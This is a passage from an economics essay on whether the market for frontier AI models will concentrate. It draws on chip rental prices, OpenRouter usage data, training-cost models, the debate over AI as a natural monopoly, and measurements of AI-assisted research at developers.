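By late 2026 the shortage was easing in places. Anthropic permanently raised the weekly limits of Claude Code, its programming agent, by 25% from September 14, according to Saini (2026) in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that in November SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, and Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips.

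The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* described start-ups that appeared to have rented too many servers. But Elon Musk said that tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). A surplus of old or scattered chips doesn't necessarily help a developer that needs large clusters of new ones.

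Chips also move between companies more easily than most factories do. Suppose an hour on a chip produces $20 worth of tokens with the leader's model and $12 worth with its rival's. When the rival's lease runs out, the leader can outbid it for the chip. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and Google on contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice, so some capacity could move within months. Chips that a rival owns would move more slowly, if at all. A shortage may therefore protect weaker developers only temporarily.

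### Different models for different work

Even with unlimited chips, one model may not be the best choice for every job. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025, Google's models led in just over half of the twelve categories of use on OpenRouter. Programmers had mostly preferred Anthropic's models until August of that year, when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast, cheap coding model.

Concentration within most uses was high. The HHI was between 3,000 and 5,000 in programming, health and marketing, and close to 8,000 in translation, but it was much lower for the platform as a whole. This can happen when different uses have different leaders. If a market has three uses of equal size, each with a different monopolist, the HHI is 10,000 in every use but only 3,333 overall.

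High concentration doesn't necessarily result from a quality lead. In translation, one developer dominated even though buyers seemed to care little about capability. They used the least capable models of any group, with an average score of 0.32 compared with 0.51 in programming, and paid only $0.17 per million tokens sent. A low price could explain the developer's dominance, as could a few large customers who happened to choose the same model.

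New releases are another test of whether buyers agree about quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the best models available when Anthropic released it in February 2025. In the roughly 20 days that Demirer and colleagues examined, it took sales almost entirely from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with little visible effect on OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. If all customers ranked models the same way, it should have taken sales from those models too. Their customers may have had different needs, or may have needed more than 20 days to switch.

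Demirer and colleagues published a later version of the study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. It uses only the OpenRouter data and reaches the same conclusion about differences between uses.

### Price tiers

Customers who agree on how good each model is may still choose different ones if some will pay more for quality than others. The OECD found that the number of developers offering the best-performing model at one or more price levels rose from two to eight in three years, which means that each of the eight has the best offer for some customers.

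Models can differ much more in price than in test scores. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its Intelligence Index, Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 and Muse Ember at 36. Muse Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder.

If Muse Wonder cost $1 per task, Muse Ember would cost 2 cents, so a buyer would choose Wonder only if the extra eight points were worth 98 cents per task. Wonder also has to compete with Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which is 21 points ahead. Unless Wonder is much cheaper than Fable, buyers who need a very capable model may choose Fable, and the rest may choose Ember.

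Most use of OpenRouter goes to models well below the frontier. In December 2025, about 90% of tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or less on the index that Demirer and colleagues used, while the best model scored above 0.7. In an August 2026 analysis, the venture capitalist Tunguz found that about 84% of the tokens from OpenRouter's most popular models came from models that scored more than 10% below the week's best.

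Six models accounted for 80% of those tokens in one week of August. Their average price was $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable 5. At those prices, a frontier model with 5% of tokens would earn 68% of revenue if the rest went to cheap models.

Even Anthropic's own customers mostly used its other models. According to data Tunguz cites from Ramp, which manages business spending, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of Anthropic's tokens and 11% of spending on Anthropic a month after launch. Tunguz concludes that buyers are sensitive to price. But Anthropic was restricting access to Fable 5 around that time, so limited supply may partly explain the low figures.

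### One main model per customer

Several models can share a market even when each customer relies on just one. Demirer and colleagues found in their Azure records that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But most of those firms gave more than 90% of their usage to a single model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation, though a substantial minority used a second model for at least 15% of their work.

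Suppose 60 companies prefer model A and 40 prefer model B. All buy the same amount, and each gives 95% of its usage to its favourite and 5% to the other. Model A then has 59% of the market and B has 41%, for an HHI of 5,162. The HHI within each company is 9,050, close to the 10,000 of a monopoly.

In such a market, a slightly better version of B will win almost all the business of the few companies that were already close to choosing B, and almost no new business from the rest. B may go from 5% to 95% of one company's usage while its share of the whole market rises by less than one percentage point. Each customer can therefore give most of its business to one model even if no model takes most of the market.

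The small share that goes to the second model may matter more than its size suggests. A company that already runs 5% of its work on a rival's model has a contract, working software and some test results, so it can move the rest quickly. It can also threaten to switch when it negotiates prices.

The Azure figures don't directly measure multihoming between developers, because nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's. A company that used GPT-4o there and bought Claude directly from Anthropic would have appeared to use one model. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that large companies add new developers but rarely replace existing ones. It also reports that their average spending on language models rose from about $4.5 million to $7 million over two years, so a developer can lose share of a customer's spending without losing any sales.

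### Switching costs and bundles

Switching costs, such as the time a company spends testing a new model in its own software, help developers keep the customers they already have. They slow the leader's growth when its rivals signed up those customers first, and they help the leader keep its own customers if it later falls behind.

New customers have nothing to switch from, so switching costs matter less when a market grows by adding customers. Suppose a weaker developer has half of a market and keeps every customer. If the market triples because new customers arrive, and they all choose the leader, the weaker developer's share falls to 17%. If it triples because every existing customer uses three times as much AI, the weaker developer still has half.

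The use of open-weight models gives some idea of how much customers care about things other than price and test scores. Demirer and colleagues found that these models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score. They write in their introduction that the open-weight share of tokens stayed below 30%, but in their weekly data it rose from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Either way, most customers were paying far more for models that scored no better.

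In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) looked for customers who could have switched to a cheaper, higher-scoring open-weight model. They estimated that such customers could have saved $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025, or about 70% of what buyers spent. Switching costs could explain why they didn't switch, but so could trust in a brand, reluctance to use foreign models or real differences in quality that the tests missed. Nagle and Yue also extrapolated their estimate from OpenRouter's small part of the market.

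Some of these customers soon switched to open-weight models. By mid-2026, such models had 69% of the OpenRouter tokens that Tunguz could classify in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*.

Bundling can keep a customer with a weaker model even when switching is easy. A subscriber who has already paid for the month can use any included model at no extra cost, up to a usage limit. If a rival's model would be worth $10 more to that subscriber this month but requires a separate $20 subscription, the subscriber will stay.

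Bundling a model with other products helps both weaker developers and the leader. Google can offer its model to companies that already use its cloud, even if the model isn't the best, while a leader with a popular subscription can use it to keep rivals out. A developer's share of the model market then depends partly on how widely its other products are used.

Developers can also move their customers to a new model without asking them to choose. Zhang and colleagues note that developers usually change the default model in their own consumer products as soon as a new one comes out. This quickly ends the old model's sales but keeps customers with the same developer.

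### Automatic routing

A router is a program that chooses a model for each request. Habit and brand loyalty don't affect its choices, but whether it sends every request to the leading model still depends on how much information it has about each one.

In the November 2024 comparison, OpenAI's model had a 55.3% chance of giving a better answer than Google's. If both cost the same, a router that always chose the model with the better average would send every request to OpenAI, as in a market with an infinite θ. A router that correctly predicted the better model for each request would send OpenAI only 55.3% of them. Better routing therefore gives the weaker model more business.

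Routers also account for price. One common design, called a cascade, tries a cheap model first and passes the request to an expensive one if the answer looks poor. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 cent per request, the expensive one costs 40 cents, and the cheap model's answer is good enough 80% of the time. The average cost is 9 cents instead of 40. The expensive model handles a fifth of requests but receives 89% of the money.

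*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites larger savings on benchmarks. A system called FrugalGPT matched the best model's quality at up to 98% lower cost, and one called RouteLLM cut costs by 85% on one test and 45% on another. A cascade works less well on long jobs, where the router may have to check all the work to recognise a bad answer.

When many companies host a model, buyers must also choose a host. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, measured six open-weight models across competing hosts. The more expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price didn't reliably predict quality. One host's version of a model was almost normal on knowledge questions but very poor at multi-step reasoning. A customer who tried the model there might reasonably conclude the model itself was bad, which could be one reason buyers pay more for closed models.

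Routing may already be more common than the Azure data suggest, since those records end in June 2025. DualEntry's *The AI Model Wars Are Creating a Market for Routers* describes companies switching during 2026 from using the most powerful model for everything to choosing a model for each job. However, it is a software vendor's blog post and gives little evidence of how many companies have switched.

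### The price ceiling set by open-weight models

Cheap models can limit what the leader charges even if few of its customers use them. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that open-weight models put a ceiling on frontier developers' prices. They compare MiniMax M2.5, which they call the most used Chinese model, at $1.15 per million tokens generated, with Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. They argue that if Anthropic raised its price too far, customers could switch suppliers by editing a setting.

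By the same reasoning as limit pricing, the most that customers will pay for the leader's model is the open-weight model's price of $1.15 plus what the difference in quality is worth to them. If a million tokens from Opus were worth only $5 more to a customer than a million from MiniMax, Anthropic couldn't charge that customer more than $6.15. Customers who compared the two and paid $25 must have thought the difference was worth at least $23.85, unless switching costs held them back.

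Buyers with hard jobs may not consider an open-weight model a substitute. In the earlier example of a 100-step job, the less reliable model wasn't worth using even for free, so discounting it couldn't limit the leader's price. Only another model that can do the job can limit that price, and it may be a closed model that is also expensive.

*The Bifurcation in the AI Market* (Tunguz, 2025) uses OpenRouter data to argue that the market was splitting. Open-weight models were 10 to 100 times cheaper, but closed developers kept their pricing power, particularly with companies that wanted precise coding work, while consumers looking for role-play moved to free models.

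Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that AI is very good at coding but point out that coding is a small part of the economy. A tax authority, for example, might use AI to find suspected fraud, but it would still have to justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal. A better model would help a little with finding cases and hardly at all with justifying or defending the decisions. If most work is like this, the quality gap has little value for most customers and their ceiling is low.

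Prices and profits are consistent with some kind of ceiling but don't show what causes it. Anthropic expected an operating profit of about $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a margin of 5%, but spending on new models also reduces its profit. Parekh reports that Anthropic's token prices fell by 49% from late August to late November, while rents for one type of Nvidia chip rose by 48%. Competition could explain why prices fell despite rising costs, but it may have come from OpenAI and Google as much as from open-weight models. An average price can also fall because customers choose cheaper models.

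The argument also requires open-weight models to stay fairly close to the frontier. In a comment on the essay, a co-author of a proposal it cites said Chinese open models were falling further behind, and linked to a US government evaluation. Tunguz found that the best open-weight model had reached 80% of the frontier's Artificial Analysis score by May 2026. If the gap in useful capability widens, Anthropic can raise its price even while MiniMax still charges $1.15.

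## How training costs limit the number of frontier developers

An open-weight model can hold down the leader's price only if somebody has paid to train it, and training a frontier model costs far more than training a weaker one. Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into three parts. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, is a large fixed cost. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a use such as giving health advice, is a smaller fixed cost for each use. Running the model is a variable cost that grows with the number of requests.

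This cost structure produces economies of scope as well as economies of scale, the falling average cost already described. A company that has trained one general model can adapt it to edit text, plan holidays and find bugs in software for much less than it would cost to train a separate model for each job.

### What an answer costs

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but running the model costs money for every answer. Arguments for a winner-take-all outcome often treat that marginal cost as zero, as He and colleagues do. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing power and infrastructure and took in $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The research firm Sacra puts the same expense at $9.9 billion in the third quarter, when revenue was $17 billion.

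If all of the third-quarter spending had gone to serving customers, it would have come to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. The true figure is lower because the spending also covered other computing, such as training and research. Goldstein and Salib (2026) suggest in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that OpenAI spent perhaps $5 billion on inference in 2025, when it expected revenue of more than $13 billion. That would be up to 38 cents per dollar, but this is a rough guess.

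The cost of one more answer also depends on how well the developer predicted demand. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic used $5 billion of computing power under short-term contracts in the third quarter, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts. Mainly because of this and a $2 billion charge for matching donations, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic had to pay more than usual to serve unexpected customers, whereas a software company can usually serve them at almost no extra cost.

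Long computing contracts have the opposite effect, because they give a developer with idle chips a strong reason to cut prices. Once the developer has to pay for a chip whether or not anyone uses it, generating one more answer costs very little until the chip is at capacity. Anthropic has signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, which it will pay over roughly two decades. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers, unlike Anthropic, can leave at any time.

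### Why a larger market may not have more developers

The economist John Sutton, whose work with Avner Shaked explained natural oligopolies, also studied how fixed costs limit the number of firms in a market. His 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* compares industries where the cost of entry is given with those where firms choose how much to spend on quality.

Suppose buyers spend a total of S on AI each year, whatever the price. Economists call this unit-elastic demand, because a 1% higher price reduces the quantity sold by about 1%. There are n identical developers, each of which has to spend F to enter and then competes on quantity, as in Cournot's model. If P is the price and c is the marginal cost, the equilibrium is

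(P − c)/P = 1/n

With two developers, half of the price is profit margin, and with ten developers only a tenth is. Each developer has revenue of S/n and keeps 1/n of it, so it earns S/n² before paying for entry. New developers keep entering until S/n² falls to F, which gives

n = √(S/F)

If S is 100 and F is 1, the market has room for ten developers, each earning just enough to cover its entry cost. An eleventh would reduce each developer's earnings to 0.83, less than the entry cost. If the market grows to 10,000 and the entry cost stays at 1, it has room for 100. The number of developers grows more slowly than the market because each additional competitor reduces all the others' margins.

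But a better product is also worth more to its seller in a larger market. If developers respond by spending more on quality, F rises too. In a market of 10,000 where a competitive model costs 100, there is still room for only ten developers.

High training costs explain why a market might have few developers, but they don't explain why one of them would dominate. Ten equal developers would each have 10% of sales. A dominant firm needs some other advantage, such as a quality lead.

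To apply the formula to AI, suppose the market is worth $200 billion a year and staying at the frontier costs $20 billion a year in research, training and staff. The $20 billion is about half of what Anthropic spends a year on computing at its third-quarter rate. The formula gives 3.2, so there is room for three developers. Both figures are guesses, but the result depends only on their ratio.

### Do developers have to spend more as the market grows?

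The market-share formula can help show how training costs limit the number of developers if k is a developer's training spending and θ is the exponent on that spending. Suppose developers together have $100 billion a year left after paying to answer requests, divided in proportion to market share. With n developers, each maximizes its profit by spending 100 × θ × (n − 1)/n² billion dollars on training.

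With an exponent of 1.3, four developers would each spend $24.4 billion and receive $25 billion. If a fifth joined, each would spend $20.8 billion and receive only $20 billion, so at least one would eventually have to leave. If the market doubled, their spending would double too, so the market would still support only four developers.

With an exponent of 0.8, five developers would each spend $12.8 billion and receive $20 billion, and ten would each spend $7.2 billion and receive $10 billion. More could enter until each one's profit was too small to cover the basic costs of a research team. Competition in training spending therefore limits the number of developers in this model only if the exponent θ is above 1, and the maximum is then θ/(θ − 1).

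Together, the OpenRouter estimates and the Llama results put the exponent on training compute at about 0.7 to 0.9, though values up to 1.3 are still plausible. The central estimate implies that there would be room for more developers as the market grows, while 1.3 implies a permanent limit of four. Sutton's argument therefore plausibly explains why there are so few frontier developers, but the evidence doesn't show that the number will stay small.

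Developers' spending on computing has risen quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. But between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold, while its spending on computing rose 3.8-fold.

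Developers must pay for computing before they know how large the market will be, so their spending and revenue may not rise together. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent twice its revenue on computing, presumably because it expected to grow. Its new commitments suggest it expects to need much more computing.

### How the market changed between 2023 and 2024

Korinek and Vipra argue that rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, while better models make the market larger. They consider it unclear whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

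In September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. At the end of that year, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft, whose products used OpenAI's models, had another 30%. Google had 7%. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a public comparison site. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

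By then, however, OpenAI's best model was 154 points ahead of the original GPT-4, which meant a 71% chance of giving the better answer. A developer could therefore pass the original GPT-4 and still be behind the frontier. OpenAI also had far more users and revenue than its rivals. The 16 developers show that many companies could afford to catch up with an older model, but not that they could all earn back the cost of training a new one.

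Competition was also strong enough to reduce profits. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months. Korinek and Vipra report that some observers thought leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, which would have left little to pay for training.

### Tipping, vertical integration and possible remedies

Korinek and Vipra warn that the market could still tip, leaving most customers with one or a few suppliers. Many online platforms went through years of costly competition before most competitors gave up and the survivors made large profits. AI has similar economies of scale and scope, and its users can also be slow to switch, but it lacks the platforms' strongest network effects because one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. Feedback from user data and AI-assisted research could also favour the leader.

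The market was already showing signs of consolidation in 2024. Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, in return for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra suggest that rising investment requirements contributed to all three deals.

Korinek and Vipra's other main concern is vertical integration. A company that trains models may also own data centres that its rivals need, or office software through which they could reach customers, and it could deny them access to either. But integration can also lower prices, because customers no longer pay a separate profit margin at each stage. The table summarises the remedies they discuss.

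| Source of concentration | Possible remedies |
|---|---|
| Exclusive data | Public training datasets, compulsory data sharing, limits on using data from a company's other businesses |
| Customers who rarely switch | Common technical standards, flat-fee access to several developers' models, user education |
| A research lead that feeds on itself | Compulsory sharing of research results, early access for outsiders to the best tools, open-weight models |
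| Vertical integration | Closer review of acquisitions and exclusive contracts, rules against favouring a developer's own products |

Data sharing can conflict with privacy law, and Korinek and Vipra caution that sharing research or weights may create safety risks. Compulsory sharing would reduce the cost of entry, F, but also the reward for making a discovery. Common standards would weaken this incentive less. They would make it easier for a new developer to win customers, but they could also help the leader by making buyers more responsive to quality.

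### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Some legal scholars go further and argue that AI may be a natural monopoly, like the railway line in the earlier example. The best-known statements of this view are Tejas Narechania's *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) and a 2024 article by Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman. Goldstein and Salib answered them in the *Minnesota Law Review* in 2026.

If C(Q) is the cost to one firm of supplying a quantity Q, the formal test for a natural monopoly is

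C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where Q = Q₁ + Q₂

Narechania argues that AI passes this test because training is expensive and answering a query is cheap, so the average cost per query keeps falling. Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small relative to the market. They compare GPT-5's training cost, perhaps $1 billion, with their figures for OpenAI's inference costs and revenue.

This reply doesn't quite answer the argument, because AI would still be a natural monopoly under the formal definition. By those figures, one firm could serve OpenAI's customers for $6 billion, while two firms would need $7 billion because each would have to train a model. But the second firm would add only 17% to total costs, and competition could easily be worth that much to customers. With S at 13 and F at 1, Sutton's formula leaves room for three developers.

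Goldstein and Salib also observe that limited capacity can make room for a second company even when fixed costs are high, as it does for power stations. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts suggest that AI developers face similar limits. But a second developer also needs chips, including some to train its own model. A general shortage of chips raises costs for both companies, so it is a weaker argument for a second company than a limit on how fast either can expand.

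Another premise is that training costs keep new competitors out. Goldstein and Salib's main objection is that a company can train a model nearly as good as the best one a few months later and for much less money, which they call fast following. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024, DeepSeek trained V3, a considerably better model, for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this figure leaves out the research that made the low cost possible, but they point out that other companies can now repeat the result without repeating the research.

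But V3 came out about 21 months after GPT-4, and a follower that far behind wins few customers who need the best model. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that better methods halve the cost of reaching a given capability every eight months. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier systems grows 3.09-fold a year. Together, these trends give the cost of following the leader by different lengths of time. The table compares that cost with a follower's expected sales, using the main OpenRouter estimate and assuming equal prices. It also includes a case where methods improve twice as fast.

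| Time behind the leader | Training cost as a share of the leader's | Training cost if methods improve twice as fast | Sales as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 58% | 45% | 50% |
| 6 months | 34% | 20% | 25% |
| 12 months | 11% | 4% | 6% |

At the slower rate of improvement, following costs less than leading but brings in less revenue for each dollar spent. At the faster rate, following is slightly more profitable than leading per dollar of training. Goldstein and Salib are right that following costs much less, but a follower may still not make money, particularly if it has to charge a lower price or compete with many other followers.

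Some developers behind the leader don't need to make money from their models. In 2024, Meta gave away its Llama models while earning its income from advertising. Companies like this can limit the leader's price even when their models are too far behind to sell at a profit.

Narechania's third premise is that more users bring more data, which leads to better models and still more users. Goldstein and Salib reply that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. Progress then depends more on designing good problems than on having many users.

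The last premise is that a handful of companies already control the frontier. Goldstein and Salib accept this but argue that they compete hard, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model within a few years. In 2017, Google looked like the obvious company to monopolize AI. It had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had plenty of money and computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it.

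Anthropic's accounts partly support the claim that competition is strong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. But that is less than 4% of third-quarter revenue, and Anthropic still had an operating margin of 15% before staff share awards and the donation charge. The market appears to be competitive but with prices still well above running costs.

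The disagreement matters for policy. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest regulating AI companies like utilities, funding competitors, or creating a public alternative. Goldstein and Salib would do nothing for now, even if AI were a natural monopoly, because the prospect of temporary profits encourages companies to innovate. They also worry that a regulator would have to choose which improvements to pursue when even experts disagree about what will work.

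They also imagine a future in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue but profit margins of 1%, with prices barely above the cost of energy and computing. This seems unlikely to last if training remains expensive. Such prices would leave little money to train the next model, so the companies would need higher margins or some would stop competing at the frontier.

### What cheaper training runs mean for entry

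In December 2026, Anthropic revealed that its training runs were smaller than many outsiders had assumed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), citing the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These included some models that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent growth in capability had come from better algorithms, although computing power was still an important foundation of AI research, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

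Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and costs $10 an hour to rent, close to the November price of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take 28 million chip-hours and cost about $280 million. That is less than 3% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter. Hundreds of companies could afford it, so the cost of one successful training run can't explain why there are so few frontier developers.

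Finding out what to train costs much more than the final training run. Korinek and Vipra note that estimates of training costs usually leave out the trial runs that come before it. A new developer has to pay for those trial runs and for researchers who know which ones to try. It often has to hire these researchers from the leading companies at a premium, and they may be reluctant to join a company with little computing power.

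Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has spent very little, since it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Many large companies could afford the difference of about $10 billion, but entering the market would cost more than that because Anthropic has also spent its revenue. A new developer without customers would have to raise that extra money from investors, and by the time it matched today's best model, the leaders would have better ones.

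Better algorithms can help new developers if they spread quickly. If a discovery lets everyone reach the frontier for a quarter of the cost, the market has room for twice as many developers under Sutton's formula, or six instead of three in the earlier example. If only the leader knows about it, the leader gains an advantage that rivals can't match just by renting more chips. Even a shared discovery may not make room for more developers if everyone spends the savings on training better models.

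According to IT之家, McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, but he acknowledged that the company can't see their training data. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had an interest in appearing efficient.

McCandlish emphasized algorithms when describing progress over time. Mertens and colleagues instead compared models with one another and found, as noted earlier, that training compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. Both can be right if leading developers adopt similar algorithmic improvements at about the same time. Those improvements would then account for much of the progress they all make, while differences in compute would account for most of the gaps between them.

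## Whether a quality lead grows or fades

When every developer adopts the same improvement, the gaps between them do not change. A lead grows only if being ahead gives the leader something its rivals lack, such as more money for chips, more data from users or better research tools.

Each of these is a feedback loop, and the market-share formula gives a rough test of whether a loop widens a gap. Suppose the leader sells r times as much as its only rival and therefore has r times as much of some resource for building its next model. Let b be the improvement in capability, in standard deviations, that ten times as much of the resource would bring. The leader's next model is then better than its rival's by b × log₁₀ r. At equal prices, the gap in sales grows if

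θ × b > ln 10

With θ at 2.74, the main estimate from OpenRouter, b has to be above 0.84. In the table, the leader starts with 60% of sales, and each new model is assumed to depend only on the resources its developer has at the time.

| Improvement from ten times the resource (b) | Leader's share after one new model | Leader's share after five new models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 58% | 53% |
| 0.84 | 60% | 60% |
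| 1.10 | 63% | 83% |

The threshold is higher where buyers respond less to capability. In the earlier example, where half of the customers can't switch, θ was about 1.3, so b would have to be above 1.77.

### Revenue, chips and user data

If both developers spend the same fraction of their revenue on training, the one with r times the sales can buy r times the compute. The Llama results suggest that ten times the compute brings a gain of 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. This loop is therefore probably too weak to widen a gap by itself, though the estimate is uncertain enough that it could. Other loops can add to the gain. If ten times as many customers brought data worth another 0.2 standard deviations, the total would be about at the threshold.

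Investors weaken the link between revenue and compute by paying for a smaller developer's chips if they expect it to grow. In late 2024, OpenAI had far more revenue than its rivals. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, OpenAI's revenue has since grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. OpenAI's early lead in revenue evidently didn't stop Anthropic from catching up.

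Todd also found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. This growth pays for much more compute, but if all the leading developers share in it, it improves the best models without widening the gaps between them.

User data can widen a model's lead only if the extra data teach it something new. The billionth request for a recipe probably doesn't, but records of long programming jobs may be more useful because automatic tests can show whether the model succeeded. OpenAI had far more users than Anthropic in late 2024, yet Zhang and colleagues found that Anthropic had the largest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of the 116 weeks they examined up to May 2026. Having many ordinary users was not enough for OpenAI to win over these customers, but Anthropic may have benefited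 from having so many programmers as users.

### Using AI to build better AI

The third loop is the newest. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much of their research is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

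To get these figures, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated the work was. The figures therefore depend on Claude's judgement of its own contribution.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the success rates on research tasks reported in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, OpenAI's agents finished without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents were much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that runs finished models (25%).

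If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller if people spend time checking its work.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week METR study at Anthropic that ended in October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

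Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%, because Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI doubles the amount of research labour and compute stays the same, progress is only 46% faster. To double the pace without more compute, AI would have to multiply labour by 3.5. A developer with the best research assistant therefore still needs chips, which links this loop to the first one.

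Faster research widens the leader's advantage in capability only if its rivals don't speed up as much. Rivals can buy access to Claude once Anthropic releases it, so the leader's edge comes from unreleased models and methods that it keeps secret. Some evidence suggests that developers guard these methods closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster.

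The leader could also gain if everyone speeds up equally. Suppose a rival is always three months behind. At the frontier's past rate of progress, that is a gap of about 0.25 standard deviations, and the leader gets 66% of sales at equal prices. If the frontier moves twice as fast, the gap grows to about 0.5 and the leader gets 80%. But AI could help the rival copy the leader sooner. If that cut the delay to six weeks, the leader's share would stay at 66%.

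### How quickly customers leave a model

These loops can help a developer, but they don't protect any particular model. A model's weights stay the same after release while newer models keep getting better.

Zhang and colleagues followed 62 model versions that were in the top tenth for capability when they appeared on OpenRouter. They measured each version's share of revenue from four weeks after launch, to give customers time to try it. The typical version lost half of that share within 12 weeks and three quarters within 20, and had about 4% of it left after a year. Shares halved in nine weeks in programming and in 29 weeks in role-play.

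A model's share can fall without its sales falling if the market grows fast enough. OpenRouter's total revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of the year earned only 8% less than at the start. The whole market grew more slowly than OpenRouter. If it grew at the same rate as OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, the same loss of share would mean a 67% to 78% fall in sales.

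Newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers stay with the same developer when they upgrade. Price cuts on older versions accounted for almost none of the loss. Zhang and colleagues assumed that a version's own appeal stops changing once it is 26 weeks old, so they attributed any later loss of share to competition. When they moved the cutoff to a year, the rivals' part fell to 53%. The calculation covers only the 28 frontier versions that were still on sale after a year.

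The speed of the decline fits their estimate of θ. In the market-share formula, a version with share s loses share at a rate of

θ × (1 − s) × g

where g is how fast its competitors improve. With θ at 2.74, g at 1.03 standard deviations a year and s at 1.6%, the rate is 2.78 log points a year. A log point is a unit for large proportional changes: losing one leaves 37% of the original amount, and losing 2.78 leaves 6%. The measured loss to all other products was 2.56 log points.

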